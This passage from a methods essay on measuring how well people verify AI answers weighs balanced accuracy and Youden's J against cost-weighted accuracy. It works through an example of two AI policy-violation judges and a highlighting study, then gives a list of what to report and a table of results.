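The main argument for these measures is that they allow fair comparisons. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that it is generally not meaningful to compare accuracies from samples with different shares of positive cases. A measure that depends on m can also improve without any improvement in people's judgment. With a more accurate model, P could rise because there are fewer errors to miss, even if those errors are harder to catch.

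*Balanced Accuracy* gives an example of two AI judges that look for policy violations in 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. Judge A catches 63 and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B has higher ordinary accuracy (90% to 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%), and the paper recommends A. In its simulations, selecting by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked models by their violation rates 75% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy.

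The main argument against them is that they do not really avoid the question of costs. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that choosing the option with the highest J amounts to assuming a particular cost ratio, and that this ratio changes with prevalence. For verification, the costs can be written as weights on the two accuracies. Minimising the average cost is the same as maximising

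m × H_c + k × (1 − m) × H_i

J weights H_c and H_i equally, which is right only if m = k × (1 − m), or k = m / (1 − m). A wrong acceptance therefore counts as much as one wrong rejection at m = 0.5, nine at m = 0.9 and 99 at m = 0.99. Smits doubts that anyone's view of a mistake changes like this between populations. For example, more men than women have lung cancer, but an oncologist would hardly care less about missing it in men.

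Of the two AI judges, A catches 16 more violations than B but also raises 64 more false alarms, so A is better if a missed violation is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. Balanced accuracy implicitly treats it as 11 times as bad. Ordinary accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, but by that measure the best policy would be to flag nothing, which scores 91.7% and beats both judges. A is probably the right choice for a safety team, but balanced accuracy alone is not enough to show that.

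The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different tasks. *Balanced Accuracy* addresses how to compare models by how often they do something, while Smits addresses how to decide on treatment for patients. Van Calster and colleagues accept measures that ignore prevalence as descriptions of how well a model separates two groups, but reject using J to set the threshold for a medical decision. In verification research, J and balanced accuracy are likewise suitable for describing how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but choosing a display for a particular workplace also requires m and k.

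In the highlighting study, highlights score higher than plain text on overall accuracy (P) at m = 0.9, which counts accepting an incorrect answer and rejecting a correct one as equally serious (k = 1). Plain text scores higher on balanced accuracy, which at the same m implicitly counts accepting an incorrect answer as nine times as serious (k = 9). The ranking changes at k = 2.9. Reporting that value lets readers compare the two formats using their own judgement of how serious each error is.

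### What to report

A study that estimates verification accuracy for a target dataset should give:

- what counts as a correct answer, who labelled the answers, and how the study scored timeouts and undecided cases
- H_c and H_i for each method, with intervals and the numbers of people, answers and judgments behind them
- the value of m, where it comes from, and P across its plausible range
- the accuracy of accepting everything, next to P
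- the share of accepted answers that are wrong and the number of correct answers rejected
- the cost ratios at which the best option changes
- the time people spent checking
- the individual judgments, so that others can reweight them

The table below gives the highlighting study's results in this form, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The intervals depend on the reading of the published ± figures explained earlier, and leave out the uncertainty from the choice of answers.

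| | Highlighted | Plain | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correct answers (H_c) | 84.5% (77–92) | 78.8% (69–89) | 100% |
| Accuracy on incorrect answers (H_i) | 54.8% (44–65) | 72.2% (65–80) | 0% |
| Overall accuracy at m = 0.8 | 78.6% | 77.5% | 80.0% |
| Overall accuracy at m = 0.9 | 81.5% (75–88) | 78.2% (69–87) | 90.0% |
| Errors among accepted answers at m = 0.9 | 5.6% | 3.8% | 10.0% |
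| Correct answers rejected, per 1,000 answers at m = 0.9 | 140 | 191 | 0 |
| Cost ratios (k) at which it is the best option at m = 0.9 | 2.5 to 2.9 | 2.9 to 25.5 | Below 2.5 |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds | None |
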